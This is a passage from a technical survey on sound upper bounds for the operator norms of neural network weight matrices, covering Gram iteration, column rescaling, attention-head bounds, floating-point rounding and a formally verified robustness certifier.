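For the random matrix, the Frobenius norm is 32 times the operator norm, and the Gram bound is 3.7 times the operator norm. Independent random columns are nearly perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries of G are small, but each row has 4,095 of them and their absolute values add up.

### Stable ranks of trained transformers

A trained weight matrix is neither random nor of rank one, so the looseness of its Frobenius bound must be measured. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports the stable rank of every attention and feed-forward weight matrix in two small language models. As a share of the largest possible rank, it averaged 0.178 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.140 in SmolLM2-360M, compared with 0.436 and 0.354 for random matrices of the same shapes.

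Training therefore concentrates the weights, but not nearly enough to make the Frobenius norm a tight bound. On average, the top singular direction held 2.2% of the sum of squared singular values in Qwen's matrices and 1.6% in SmolLM2's. The Frobenius norm is 6.7 times the operator norm at a share of 2.2%, and 7.9 times at 1.6%. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a stable rank of 0.178 times its width, it would be 27 times the operator norm.

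The Frobenius norm exceeds the operator norm because the matrices have a long tail of singular values that are smaller than σ1 but not negligible. In Altaf's measurements, 90% of the sum of squared singular values was spread over 59% of the directions in Qwen's matrices and 56% in SmolLM2's. All of these directions add to the Frobenius norm, but the operator norm depends only on the top one.

These measurements cover matrices that hold all heads' weights side by side. A single head's 64-column slice has rank at most 64, so its Frobenius norm is at most 8 times its operator norm. Altaf gives the stable rank of a large m × n random matrix as roughly m·n/(√m + √n)². For a 4,096 × 64 matrix this is about 51, so the factor for an untrained head is about 7.1, already close to the worst case of 8.

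Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, report low stable ranks in six larger or older models, including GPT-2, Phi-2 and GPT-J. They define stable rank as ‖W‖_F/σ1, without the usual square, so it equals the factor by which the Frobenius norm overestimates the operator norm. They describe the values as drastically smaller than the matrices' dimensions, but this is weak evidence of structure, since a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would have a stable rank of only 32 by this definition.

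Their main result links the ratio to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Let λ be the strength of the decay, K the number of layers and L the training loss. If training has reached a point where the weights no longer change, then

average of σ1/‖W‖_F over the layers ≥ √(λ / L^(1/2 − 1/K)).

Stronger decay raises this lower limit, which makes the Frobenius norm a tighter bound on average. In deep linear networks, the hidden weight matrices end up with rank one. The proofs require that training has fully converged and that scaling the weights by some factor scales the network's output by a fixed power of that factor. Practical transformers don't meet the scaling condition. In a small experiment with two hidden layers of width 10, the average rose with stronger decay.

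The Frobenius norm suits fine-tuning better. When further training changes W to W + ΔW, the new operator norm is at most the old one plus the operator norm of ΔW. Altaf found that updates are more concentrated than the weights. After instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top direction of the update held 4.2% of the sum of squares, so the Frobenius norm overestimated the update's operator norm by a factor of 4.9. Someone with a tight bound for the original matrix can add the Frobenius norm of the update, and the overestimate hardly matters if the update is small.

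### Rescaling the discs

Positive weights can tighten the Gram bound without another matrix multiplication. Choose a positive number d_i for each row and replace every entry G_ij with G_ij·d_j/d_i. The eigenvalues stay the same, because if G·v = λ·v, then the vector with entries v_i/d_i is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same λ. The diagonal entries also stay the same, but the radii of the discs change. Gershgorin's theorem now gives

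σ1² ≤ the largest value, over all rows i, of (1/d_i)·Σ_j |G_ij|·d_j.

For A, the weights 1 and 0.5 turn the rows of G into (9, 1.5) and (6, 5). The first disc shrinks and ends at 10.5, while the second grows and ends at 11, so the bound falls from √12 to √11, or 3.317, which is 2% too high.

Any positive weights give a sound bound, however they were found, so they can come from power iteration. The fourth round for A started from the vector (0.851, 0.525) and gave the estimate 3.252. Used as weights, the same two numbers give an upper bound of 3.294. If the vector has negative or zero entries, one takes absolute values and replaces zeros with a small positive number.

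The best weights lower the bound on σ1² to the largest eigenvalue of |G|, the matrix of absolute values of G. If G has no negative entries, this bound equals σ1². For u·uᵀ, using u as the weights gives exactly 200. But rescaling cannot recover the signs that the absolute values discard. For the projection (I + H)/2, all absolute row sums lie between 32.48 and 32.5, and so does the largest eigenvalue of |G|, so no choice of weights can lower the bound on σ1 noticeably below 5.70, although the norm is 1.

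### Almost-orthogonal layers

The same row sums can be used to rescale a matrix so that it satisfies a bound chosen in advance. In *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, Prach and Lampert (2022) divide the i-th column of any matrix W by √s_i, where s_i is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in row i of WᵀW. (If s_i is zero, the column is already zero and is left unchanged.) The resulting matrix has an operator norm of at most 1.

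Their proof doesn't need Gershgorin's theorem. For any symmetric matrix M and any vector w,

wᵀ·M·w ≤ Σ_ij |M_ij|·|w_i|·|w_j| ≤ Σ_ij |M_ij|·(w_i² + w_j²)/2 = Σ_i (Σ_j |M_ij|)·w_i².

The middle step uses the fact that 2ab is never larger than a² + b², and the last one uses the symmetry of M. Now let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/√s_i, so that W·D is the rescaled matrix, and let v be any vector of length 1. Setting M = WᵀW and w = D·v gives

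‖W·D·v‖² ≤ Σ_i s_i·(v_i/√s_i)² = Σ_i v_i² = 1.

If we set w = v instead, the same inequality gives the Gram bound for W itself.

For A, the row sums of the Gram matrix are 12 and 8. Dividing the columns by √12 and √8 gives a matrix with rows (0.866, 0.354) and (0, 0.707), whose singular values are 1 and 0.612. Dividing all of A by its Frobenius norm gives singular values of 0.870 and 0.492. Here, the column scaling brings the largest singular value to the allowed maximum of 1. It also moves the ratio of the two singular values closer to 1, which dividing by a single number cannot do because it leaves the ratio unchanged.

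The method needs no iteration, and its guarantee holds for every W. But it changes the matrix, so it is used to build networks rather than to measure existing ones. Prach and Lampert note that dividing a trained network's weights by their norms works badly, because the range of its outputs shrinks by the product of all the factors. They therefore rescale throughout training. The optimiser adjusts W freely, and the network computes with the rescaled matrix. After training, the factors become part of the weights, so predictions take no extra time.

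The method is named after the matrices that training produces. The row sums are tight when the columns of W are perpendicular. If the columns are not perpendicular, the rescaling may shrink the outputs more than necessary, which makes the training loss harder to reduce. Prach and Lampert found that the optimiser moves towards nearly perpendicular columns for this reason, without any explicit constraint.

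Brau and colleagues describe a related layer, SLL, that uses the same row sums and has a shortcut, meaning that it adds a correction to an unchanged copy of its input x. It computes x − 2·W·D²·σ(Wᵀ·x + b), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a vector of constants and D² has the entries 1/s_i. Despite the shortcut, the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. Transformers also have shortcuts of this kind around their attention layers.

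### Scaling weight updates in Muon

Optimisers for large models have recently begun to use these row sums too. Muon, which the developers of Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted, orthogonalises each weight update before applying it. It aims to replace an update with singular value decomposition U·Σ·Vᵀ with U·Vᵀ, in which every singular value is 1. A full decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplications. Each round changes every singular value s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵, with coefficients that push the values towards 1.

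The convergence guarantee requires a starting matrix with an operator norm of at most 1, so a sound bound is useful here. The usual choice is to divide by the Frobenius norm. For a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this leaves a largest singular value of only about 0.03. When a singular value s is this small, the terms s³ and s⁵ are negligible and each round mostly multiplies s by a, so the early rounds mainly undo the excessive scaling.

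*Turbo-Muon* (Boissin, Massena and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Frobenius norm with Prach and Lampert's column scaling. On the same random matrix, the largest singular value after scaling is about 0.28. The first Newton–Schulz round computes the Gram matrix anyway, so the row sums add almost no time.

The error here is the distance to U·Vᵀ on random matrices of width 4,096, measured as a Frobenius norm divided by √4,096. After five rounds, the original Muon had an error of 0.25 and an improved version 0.17. Column scaling reduced the error to 0.06. With only four rounds it was 0.12, still lower than that of either older version after five. Dropping the fifth round cut the time from 59 to 46 milliseconds. The paper's larger headline speed-up, 2.83 times over the original Muon, also includes gains from faster code.

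Orthogonalisation is a small part of training, so total training time falls only modestly. Training a small GPT model to a fixed loss took 266.0 seconds instead of 273.8. Training an image classifier on ImageNet took 407 minutes instead of 422, and its accuracy was 69.36% instead of 69.56%.

Unlike dividing by a single number, column scaling changes the singular vectors, so with more rounds the method converges to the orthogonal matrix nearest to the rescaled update, not to U·Vᵀ. Boissin and colleagues prove that the result still points in a direction that reduces the loss, at least for a small enough step. In their measurements with four or five rounds, the benefit of the better starting point outweighs the error from the shifted target.

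## Gram iteration: upper bounds that tighten with each matrix squaring

Bounds computed directly from a matrix's entries are sound, but for the weights of real networks they can be many times too high. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports that the Frobenius norm and the row–column bound overestimate the norms of hidden layers in several small classifiers by factors of 4 to 16. The product of these factors over all layers is between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, large enough to make every certificate useless. Murray's program therefore uses Gram iteration, which starts from the Frobenius norm and lowers it step by step without going below the true norm.

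### Squaring before taking the norm

Every singular value of the Gram matrix AᵀA is the square of a singular value of A, so the operator norm of AᵀA is σ1². The Frobenius norm of AᵀA is at least that large. Taking square roots gives

σ1 ≤ √‖AᵀA‖_F.

For the matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), the Gram matrix has rows (9, 3) and (3, 5). Its Frobenius norm is √124, or 11.136. The square root of that, 3.337, is 2.5% above the operator norm of A, whereas the Frobenius norm of A itself is 15% above it.

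The bound improves for two reasons. Squaring reduces the smaller singular values' share of the Frobenius norm. In A, σ2 is 57% of σ1, but σ2² is only 32% of σ1². Taking the square root then roughly halves the remaining relative error. ‖AᵀA‖_F is 5% higher than σ1², so its square root is only about 2.5% higher than σ1.

The same step works again on the Gram matrix. Squaring the matrix with rows (9, 3) and (3, 5) gives a matrix with rows (90, 42) and (42, 34), whose operator norm is σ1⁴. The fourth root of its Frobenius norm is 3.261, which is 0.13% above σ1.

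### Schatten norms and the worst case

The Schatten norm of order p is

(σ1^p + σ2^p + σ3^p + …)^(1/p).

Order 2 gives the Frobenius norm. As p grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum, and the Schatten norm falls towards σ1.

Let A_1 = A and A_(t+1) = A_tᵀ·A_t, so that A_t is the result of t − 1 squarings. Each squaring squares all the singular values, so those of A_t are the numbers σ_i^(2^(t−1)). The squared Frobenius norm of A_t is the sum of their squares, and therefore

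‖A_t‖_F^(1/2^(t−1)) = (Σ_i σ_i^(2^t))^(1/2^t).

The right-hand side is the Schatten norm of order 2^t. The sum includes σ1^(2^t) and has no negative terms, so the norm is never below σ1. If A has rank r, the sum has r non-zero terms, each at most σ1^(2^t), so the norm is at most r^(1/2^t)·σ1.

The table shows how fast this worst-case factor falls for a rank-64 matrix, alongside the actual bounds for A and approximate bounds for the random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from the previous section.

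| t | Squarings | Schatten order | Largest factor, rank 64 | Bound for A (σ1 = 3.257) | Bound for random matrix (σ1 = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3.742 | 64 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.83 | 3.337 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 1.68 | 3.261 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 1.30 | 3.257 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 1.14 | 3.257 | 2.23 |

The size of the matrix has little effect on the number of squarings needed. A matrix of rank 4,096 needs only one more squaring than a matrix of rank 64 to reach the same factor, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. Dividing the upper bound by r^(1/2^t) gives a lower bound on σ1, so a single run bounds the norm from both sides. After nine squarings of a rank-64 matrix, the two bounds are 0.41% apart.

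### Speed of convergence

If σ2 is smaller than σ1 and the other singular values are smaller still, the relative error is eventually close to (σ2/σ1)^(2^t)/2^t. Each squaring doubles the exponent, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits. For A, the error falls from 2.5% to 0.13% to 0.0007%. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, the 2023 paper that introduced the method for neural networks, calls this convergence superlinear.

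Convergence is slower when several singular values tie for the largest. The 64 × 64 identity matrix, whose singular values are all 1, gives exactly the worst-case factors in the table, and the excess over 1 roughly halves with each further squaring. This matrix is a counterexample to the claim in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) that convergence is quadratic for every matrix. The last step of the paper's proof mistakenly adds two leading terms that cancel. The upper bound does not depend on that step and remains valid.

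For any matrix with 4,096 columns, ten squarings are enough to bring the bound to within 0.41% of σ1, however close together the singular values are. Power iteration needs about 1,270 updates for a comparable guarantee.

### The algorithm and its scale factors

Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large or too small for 32-bit arithmetic. After seven squarings, the entries of A have grown to roughly σ1^128, or about 10⁶⁶, which exceeds the 32-bit limit of about 10³⁸. The failure is more dangerous for a matrix with norm 0.3, because its entries shrink to about 10⁻⁶⁷, the computer rounds them to zero, and the program returns a false upper bound of zero.

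The 2023 paper avoids both problems by rescaling the matrix before each squaring and undoing the rescaling at the end. Delattre and colleagues give this procedure for N squarings of a matrix W:

1. Set r = 0.
2. Compute f = ‖W‖_F. Replace r by 2·(r + ln f), and W by W/f.
3. Replace W by WᵀW.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until there have been N squarings.
5. Return ‖W‖_F^(1/2^N)·e^(r/2^N).

The running total r is the logarithm of everything the program has divided out so far. The doubling in line 2 is needed because dividing W by f divides its Gram matrix by f².

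Without the last factor in line 5, the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. With N = 1, the program divides A by √14, and the rescaled Gram matrix has a Frobenius norm of 0.795, whose square root, 0.892, is far below the true norm. Multiplying by e^(r/2), which is √14, restores the correct bound of 3.337. Without this factor, the result is at most 1 for every matrix, because W has a Frobenius norm of 1 before each squaring and squaring cannot increase it.

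The procedure is differentiable, so a training program can use it to penalise large norms. In exact arithmetic, it gives a valid upper bound after any number of rounds, so there is no need to check for convergence. Rounding errors inside the loop need separate bounds, which Murray tracks and adds to the result.

### Experiments and costs

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* reports that Gram iteration is more precise, needs less computation and scales better than other leading methods for convolutional layers. Gram iteration needs far fewer iterations than power iteration, but each one takes much more computation.

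Gram iteration computes (WᵀW)^2048 from a matrix W in twelve squarings, while 2,000 rounds of power iteration multiply a vector by (WᵀW)^2000, which is nearly the same power. If W has 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the first squaring takes 2 billion multiplications and each later one takes 1 billion, for a total of 13 billion. The 2,000 rounds of power iteration take 8 billion. Gram iteration can still be faster in practice, because graphics processors handle a few large matrix products far more efficiently than thousands of small steps that must run one after another.

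For larger matrices, power iteration takes fewer operations. Squaring an n × n matrix takes up to n³ multiplications, while a round of power iteration takes 2n². At n = 4,096, one full squaring therefore takes as many multiplications as 2,048 rounds, so there is little reason to use Gram iteration when a good estimate is enough. Gram iteration also needs the matrix entries in memory, so it can't be used on Jacobians too large to write out in full.

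Gram iteration's extra computation produces an upper bound, while power iteration may not even give a good estimate after a modest number of rounds. Delattre and colleagues tested both methods on random convolutional layers and compared the results with exact norms. Power iteration could still be well below the true value after 100 rounds, while six Gram iterations gave the most accurate results of the methods they tried.

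For matrices that are far from square, starting from the smaller of WᵀW and WWᵀ greatly reduces the work. Murray did this for an image classifier whose first layer has 512 rows and 3,072 columns, cutting the time for that layer from minutes to seconds. After the first product, each squaring takes 512³ multiplications, 216 times fewer than the 3,072³ needed with the larger matrix.

Murray's certifier runs 12 iterations for each matrix, though 11 were enough for convergence to within 0.1% on all the models. It computes the norms only once per model, which on a laptop took 5.5 seconds for the smallest image classifier and 192 seconds for a network with five hidden layers of width 1,024. An earlier certifier that used exact fractions needed tens of hours for a network that Murray's handles in 19.5 seconds. All of these are plain feed-forward networks without attention.

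### Finishing with row sums

The last step can use norms other than the Frobenius norm. Delattre and colleagues prove a similar bound for every consistent matrix norm, meaning one that satisfies ‖A·B‖ ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖, such as the largest absolute row sum.

The reason is short. After at least one squaring, A_t is symmetric and λ = σ1^(2^(t−1)) is one of its eigenvalues. Let v be the eigenvector and let V be a square matrix in which every column is v. Then A_t·V = λ·V, so

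λ·‖V‖ = ‖A_t·V‖ ≤ ‖A_t‖·‖V‖.

Dividing by ‖V‖ gives λ ≤ ‖A_t‖, and taking the root bounds σ1. When the norm is the maximum absolute row sum and there is a single squaring, this is the Gershgorin bound on the Gram matrix.

The theorem is also stated for t = 1, before any squaring, but that case is false for row sums, which are guaranteed to bound the norm only from the first Gram matrix onward. If all n tokens attend only to the first, the attention matrix has row sums of 1 but a norm of √n.

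For A, the row-sum bounds after one, two and three squarings are 3.464, 3.390 and 3.329, which are worse than the Frobenius bounds of 3.337, 3.261 and 3.257. As the squarings continue, A_t approaches a matrix of rank one, for which the Frobenius norm is exact. For A, the largest row sum of that rank-one matrix stays 19% too high, and only taking the root reduces this error. Row sums do better when the columns are nearly perpendicular. They are exact for the identity, and after one squaring of the random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix they give a bound of 7.4, compared with 9.5 from the Frobenius norm. Both bounds take little computation compared with the squaring, so a program can compute both and keep the smaller.

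Delattre and colleagues also use these row sums to improve the column scaling of Prach and Lampert, which divides each column by the square root of a row sum of the Gram matrix. They instead use the row sums of a later matrix in the sequence and take a correspondingly higher root. The norm of the scaled matrix is still at most 1 but is closer to 1, so the layer shrinks its input less. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, this raised the accuracy of a small network from 71.06% to 72.44%. The share of images that the network classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.141 rose from 62.78% to 63.49%.

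### The query–key matrix of one head

For an attention head, the query–key matrix M = W_Q·W_Kᵀ is d × d, where d is the model's width. Its rank is at most d_k, the head's width, as *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) notes. In Mistral-7B, d is 4,096 and d_k is 128, so forming M takes about 2.1 billion multiplications (d²·d_k), and each squaring would take another 69 billion. Nearly all of the work of squaring would be unnecessary, because M has at most 128 non-zero singular values.

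In *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training*, Emadi (2026) runs power iteration without forming M, multiplying a vector first by W_Kᵀ and then by W_Q, to predict how large attention scores can become and prevent overflow during training with 8-bit numbers. Emadi runs five rounds from a random start, then one per training step, and adds a safety margin. The result is still an estimate from below. The algorithm also applies the weights of all heads in a layer at once, so it estimates the norm of the sum of their query–key matrices. That sum can have a smaller norm than one of its terms, for example if two heads nearly cancel, so a certificate must treat each head separately.

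Gram iteration can use the factors too. The method below is a derivation from textbook facts about eigenvalues, not a published algorithm.

The squared singular values of M are the eigenvalues of

MᵀM = W_K·(W_QᵀW_Q)·W_Kᵀ.

For any two matrices X and Y whose products X·Y and Y·X both exist, those products have the same non-zero eigenvalues: if X·Y·v = λ·v, then Y·X·(Y·v) = λ·(Y·v). Moving W_K from the front to the back therefore leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged and gives the much smaller matrix

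N = (W_QᵀW_Q)·(W_KᵀW_K),

which has only d_k rows and d_k columns. Its largest eigenvalue is σ1², where σ1 is the norm of M.

N is generally not symmetric, so its singular values differ from its eigenvalues, and ordinary Gram iteration on N would converge to the wrong number. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, avoids this problem because it always equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of N^p are the numbers σ_i^(2p), and none of them is negative, so for every positive whole number p

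σ1 ≤ trace(N^p)^(1/(2p)) ≤ d_k^(1/(2p))·σ1.

The middle expression is the Schatten norm of M of order 2p. Each successive squaring of N, computed as N·N rather than NᵀN, doubles p. The last doubling needs no matrix product, because the trace of B·B is the sum of B_ij·B_ji over all i and j.

For example, let W_Q have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let W_K have rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The Gram matrix of W_Q has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and that of W_K has rows (1, 0) and (0, 4), so their product N has rows (2, 4) and (1, 8). The trace of N is 10, which gives the bound √10 = 3.162, the Frobenius norm of M. The trace of N² is 2·2 + 4·1 + 1·4 + 8·8 = 76, and its fourth root gives the bound 2.953. The trace of N⁴ is 5,488, and its eighth root gives the bound 2.9338, close to the true norm of 2.9335. Gram iteration on N would instead converge to a bound of 3.021.

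At the dimensions of Mistral-7B, the two small Gram matrices take 2·d·d_k² multiplications, about 134 million. Multiplying them together takes another 2.1 million, as does each squaring of N. Seven squarings and the trace shortcut give the Schatten norm of order 512, which is at most 1% too high. The total is about 151 million multiplications, compared with about 550 billion for ordinary Gram iteration on M to reach the same order. One round of power iteration through the factors takes 2.1 million multiplications, so the sound bound takes as much work as 72 rounds. As with ordinary Gram iteration, the program must rescale N between squarings and restore the scaling factors at the end.

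The value–output product W_V·W_O has the same structure. Its squared norm is the largest eigenvalue of (W_VᵀW_V)·(W_O·W_Oᵀ), so the same bound applies.

Multiplying separate bounds for W_Q and W_K usually gives a looser result. Emadi shows that the norm of the product equals the product of the norms only if the top right singular vectors of the two matrices coincide. In the small example, the product of the norms is √3·2 = 3.464, which is 18% above the norm of M.

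### Heads with rotary position embeddings

Many recent models, including Mistral-7B and Llama 2, rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The matrix that determines the scores is then W_Q·R·W_Kᵀ, where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The norm of W_Q·W_Kᵀ applies only when a token attends to itself.

Inserting a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ can increase the norm of their product. If W_Q = diag(1, 0) and W_K = diag(0, 1), then W_Q·W_Kᵀ is zero, but a quarter turn between them gives a matrix of norm 1. Emadi found no such increase in any layer of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B, but describes a proof as an open problem. The product of the separate norms of W_Q and W_K is a valid upper bound at every distance, because rotations do not change lengths.

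A tighter sound bound is possible if the text has a maximum length. For each rotation R, the squared norm is the largest eigenvalue of Rᵀ·(W_QᵀW_Q)·R·(W_KᵀW_K), and the two Gram matrices are the same for every R. At the dimensions of Mistral-7B, each distance takes eight small matrix products, or about 17 million multiplications, not counting the rotations. If tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens has 4,096 possible distances. Covering all of them takes about 69 billion multiplications per head, the same as squaring one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

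## Keeping the bound valid in computer arithmetic

In exact arithmetic, Gram iteration never returns a number below the operator norm. But processors round almost every result, and rounding down may put the computed bound below the norm. A program meant to produce sound bounds therefore has to account for its rounding errors.

### How rounding breaks an upper bound

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the available numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012) apart. By default, the processor rounds each result to the nearest available number.

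A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose first entry is 1 and whose other 16,777,215 entries are all 2⁻¹³ has an operator norm of 1.00012 and a Frobenius norm of 1.118. A program that adds up the squared entries in order starts at 1 and then adds 2⁻²⁶ millions of times. Each addition is too small to change the total after rounding, so the program returns a Frobenius norm of 1, which is below even the operator norm.

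A library's singular value decomposition has the same weakness. The operator norm of the matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2) is √(7 + √13), which is irrational, so every floating-point answer is slightly wrong and may well be too low. Textbooks guarantee that the computed singular values are exact for some matrix very close to A, but they usually state the distance only up to an unspecified modest constant, which is good enough for engineering but not for a proof.

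### Directed rounding, intervals and exact fractions

The IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic lets a program choose the direction of rounding. If every squaring, addition and square root rounds up, the computed Frobenius norm can't fall below the true one, but it can be much too high. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix above, each tiny square now raises the total to the next representable number, and the program returns almost 2. Adding the small squares first avoids this and gives 1.118.

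An upper bound on x − y needs a lower bound on y, so rounding up is not enough when a formula contains subtractions. Interval arithmetic therefore replaces each number with a pair of bounds, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. Rump (2014), in *Verified Bounds for the p-Norm Condition Number*, notes that this immediately gives sound bounds on the Frobenius norm and on the largest row and column sums, but the operator norm needs other methods. Running power iteration in interval arithmetic would not help, because it would only enclose an estimate that is at most σ1.

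Intervals can also grow quickly, because interval arithmetic ignores relationships between quantities. If x lies between 1 and 2, the interval for x − x runs from −1 to 1. In a survey of verification methods, Rump uses Gaussian elimination in interval arithmetic as an example of how the naive approach fails.

Exact fractions avoid rounding. Every floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, so a program can add and multiply such numbers without error if it keeps all the digits. But each squaring of a matrix roughly doubles the number of digits. Starting from 24 binary digits, twelve squarings produce about 98,000 binary digits per entry, or about 30,000 decimal digits. Most square roots also cannot be written as fractions, so the program has to replace them with slightly larger fractions.

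### Proving a guess by factorisation

Guessing a bound and then proving it is often easier. Let c be a guessed upper bound on σ1, such as a power-iteration estimate raised slightly. The eigenvalues of c²I − AᵀA are c² − σ_i², so c is a valid upper bound exactly when none of them is negative. A symmetric matrix is positive definite when all its eigenvalues are positive.

The standard test for this is the Cholesky factorisation, which tries to write a symmetric matrix as L·Lᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. In exact arithmetic it succeeds with a positive diagonal only if the matrix is positive definite. For the matrix A, four rounds of power iteration gave the estimate 3.252. Raising it to 3.26 gives the matrix

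c²I − AᵀA = (1.6276, −3; −3, 5.6276),

with a semicolon between its rows. The first diagonal entry of L is √1.6276 = 1.276, and the entry below it is −3/1.276 = −2.351. The square of the last diagonal entry is 5.6276 − 9/1.6276 = 0.098. This is positive, so σ1 is below 3.26. With c = 3.25 the last square would be −0.198 and the factorisation would fail, as it should.

In floating-point arithmetic, a factorisation may run to completion even if the matrix has a slightly negative eigenvalue, so completion alone does not prove that the matrix is positive definite. *Numerical methods for accurate computation of the eigenvalues of Hermitian matrices* (2020) includes a theorem by Demmel that the algorithm must fail if the smallest eigenvalue, after scaling, is far enough below zero. The same work describes a matrix that is positive definite by construction but has a negative eigenvalue once a computer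 rounds its entries.

The solution is to check the result. Let M be the matrix to be tested and L̃ the computed factor, with all its rounding errors. The product L̃·L̃ᵀ has no negative eigenvalues whatever L̃ is, because vᵀ·L̃·L̃ᵀ·v is the squared length of L̃ᵀ·v. Let r be an upper bound on the largest absolute row sum of M − L̃·L̃ᵀ, including any rounding error in computing it. By Weyl's inequality, adding a symmetric matrix E to another symmetric matrix moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖, and ‖E‖ is at most the largest absolute row sum of E. No eigenvalue of M can therefore be below −r, and

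σ1 ≤ √(c² + r).

Even a crude factor gives a good bound. Rounding L in the example to two decimals gives entries of 1.28, −2.35 and 0.31. The largest row sum of the difference is 0.0188, so σ1 is at most √10.6464, or 3.263, which is 0.2% too high.

*Weil positivity in compact windows* (2026), a number theory preprint, states this lemma and distinguishes the exact matrix from the one the computer stores. The distinction matters here too, because the computed AᵀA contains rounding errors. If interval arithmetic bounds the absolute error in each entry by the corresponding entry of a symmetric matrix R, the largest row sum of R must be added to r.

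*Method for Verifying Solutions of Sparse Linear Systems with General Coefficients* (2024) applies the idea to the smallest singular value. It encloses AᵀA − αI in a matrix of intervals and passes the enclosure to `isspd`, a function in the MATLAB toolbox INTLAB. If `isspd` proves that every symmetric matrix in the enclosure is positive definite, the smallest singular value is at least √α. If `isspd` proved the same for an enclosure of c²I − AᵀA, c would be an upper bound on the operator norm.

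For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, forming AᵀA takes about 34 billion multiplications if the program uses symmetry. The factorisation and the product L̃·L̃ᵀ take about 11 billion each. The total is less than the 69 billion for one full squaring in Gram iteration, although bounding the rounding errors requires additional work. The resulting bound is almost as tight as the initial estimate. A failed test proves nothing, so one tries a larger c.

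Mathematicians developed such methods for other purposes. Rump (2011), in *Verified Bounds for Singular Values*, presents several ways to bound the operator norm and explains that verified solutions of differential equations require reasonably tight bounds. *Verified error bounds for the singular values of structured matrices* (2025) continues this work for matrices that arise in computer-assisted proofs.

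### A certifier verified in Dafny

A program can contain mistakes even if its method is sound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) addresses this with a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer states what each function must guarantee, and Dafny accepts the code only if it can prove those guarantees. Dafny's real numbers compile to exact fractions, so the certifier's own arithmetic has no hidden rounding.

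The certifier bounds the norm of each weight matrix M by Gram iteration:

1. Compute G = MᵀM exactly.
2. Find a fraction r that is at least ‖G‖_F.
3. Divide G by r and cut off every entry after 16 decimals. The result is the new M. Let e be a fraction at least as large as the Frobenius norm of the part that was lost.
4. Store r and e, and repeat from line 1 for the chosen number of rounds.
5. Find a fraction s that is at least the Frobenius norm of the final M. Going through the stored pairs from last to first, replace s with a fraction that is at least √(r·(s + e)).

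The rescaling works as in ordinary Gram iteration. The truncation stops the number of digits from growing, so each round after the first takes about the same time. By Weyl's inequality, the norm of G/r is at most the norm of the truncated matrix plus e, so line 5 adds e to s before it undoes the scaling and the squaring.

The term e is needed for soundness. Suppose the program keeps only two decimals and runs one round on A. With r = 11.14, the entries 9, 3 and 5 of the Gram matrix become 0.80, 0.26 and 0.44 after division and truncation. The truncated matrix has operator norm 0.936. If later rounds brought s down to that value, the program would return √(11.14·0.936) = 3.229 without e, which is below the true norm of 3.257. The part lost to truncation has a Frobenius norm of about 0.0177, and including this norm raises the result to 3.260.

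For square roots, the certifier uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess g for √x with (g + x/g)/2. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the new guess is never below √x, so the program can stop after any step and still have an upper bound. For x = 2, the guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, and √2 is about 1.414214.

The certifier then multiplies together the norm bounds of all layers but the last, and multiplies the result by the same row-difference length that Tsuzuku and colleagues use for the last layer. It certifies an output if the highest score exceeds every other score by more than this product times the radius. Computing the norms is slow but happens only once per model. Checking each output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

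Tobler and colleagues assume three facts as axioms in their Dafny proof: ‖MᵀM‖ = ‖M‖², ‖M‖ ≤ ‖M‖_F, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. They also specify the square root and the operator norm by their properties instead of constructing them. All of this is textbook mathematics, so the axioms are less of a risk than a possible mismatch between the formal statement and the network that people actually run.

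### Three flaws in the reference implementation

Tobler and colleagues also examined the program published with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, which estimates norms by power iteration. They found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

The most damaging bug was in the normalisation. When the program rescaled the vector in power iteration, it divided by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but if the weights are tiny, the added constant can be larger than the length. The vector then shrinks in every round, and the estimate comes out too low. For a layer with the single weight 0.00001, the program returned a norm of 0.00000943, which is 6% too low.

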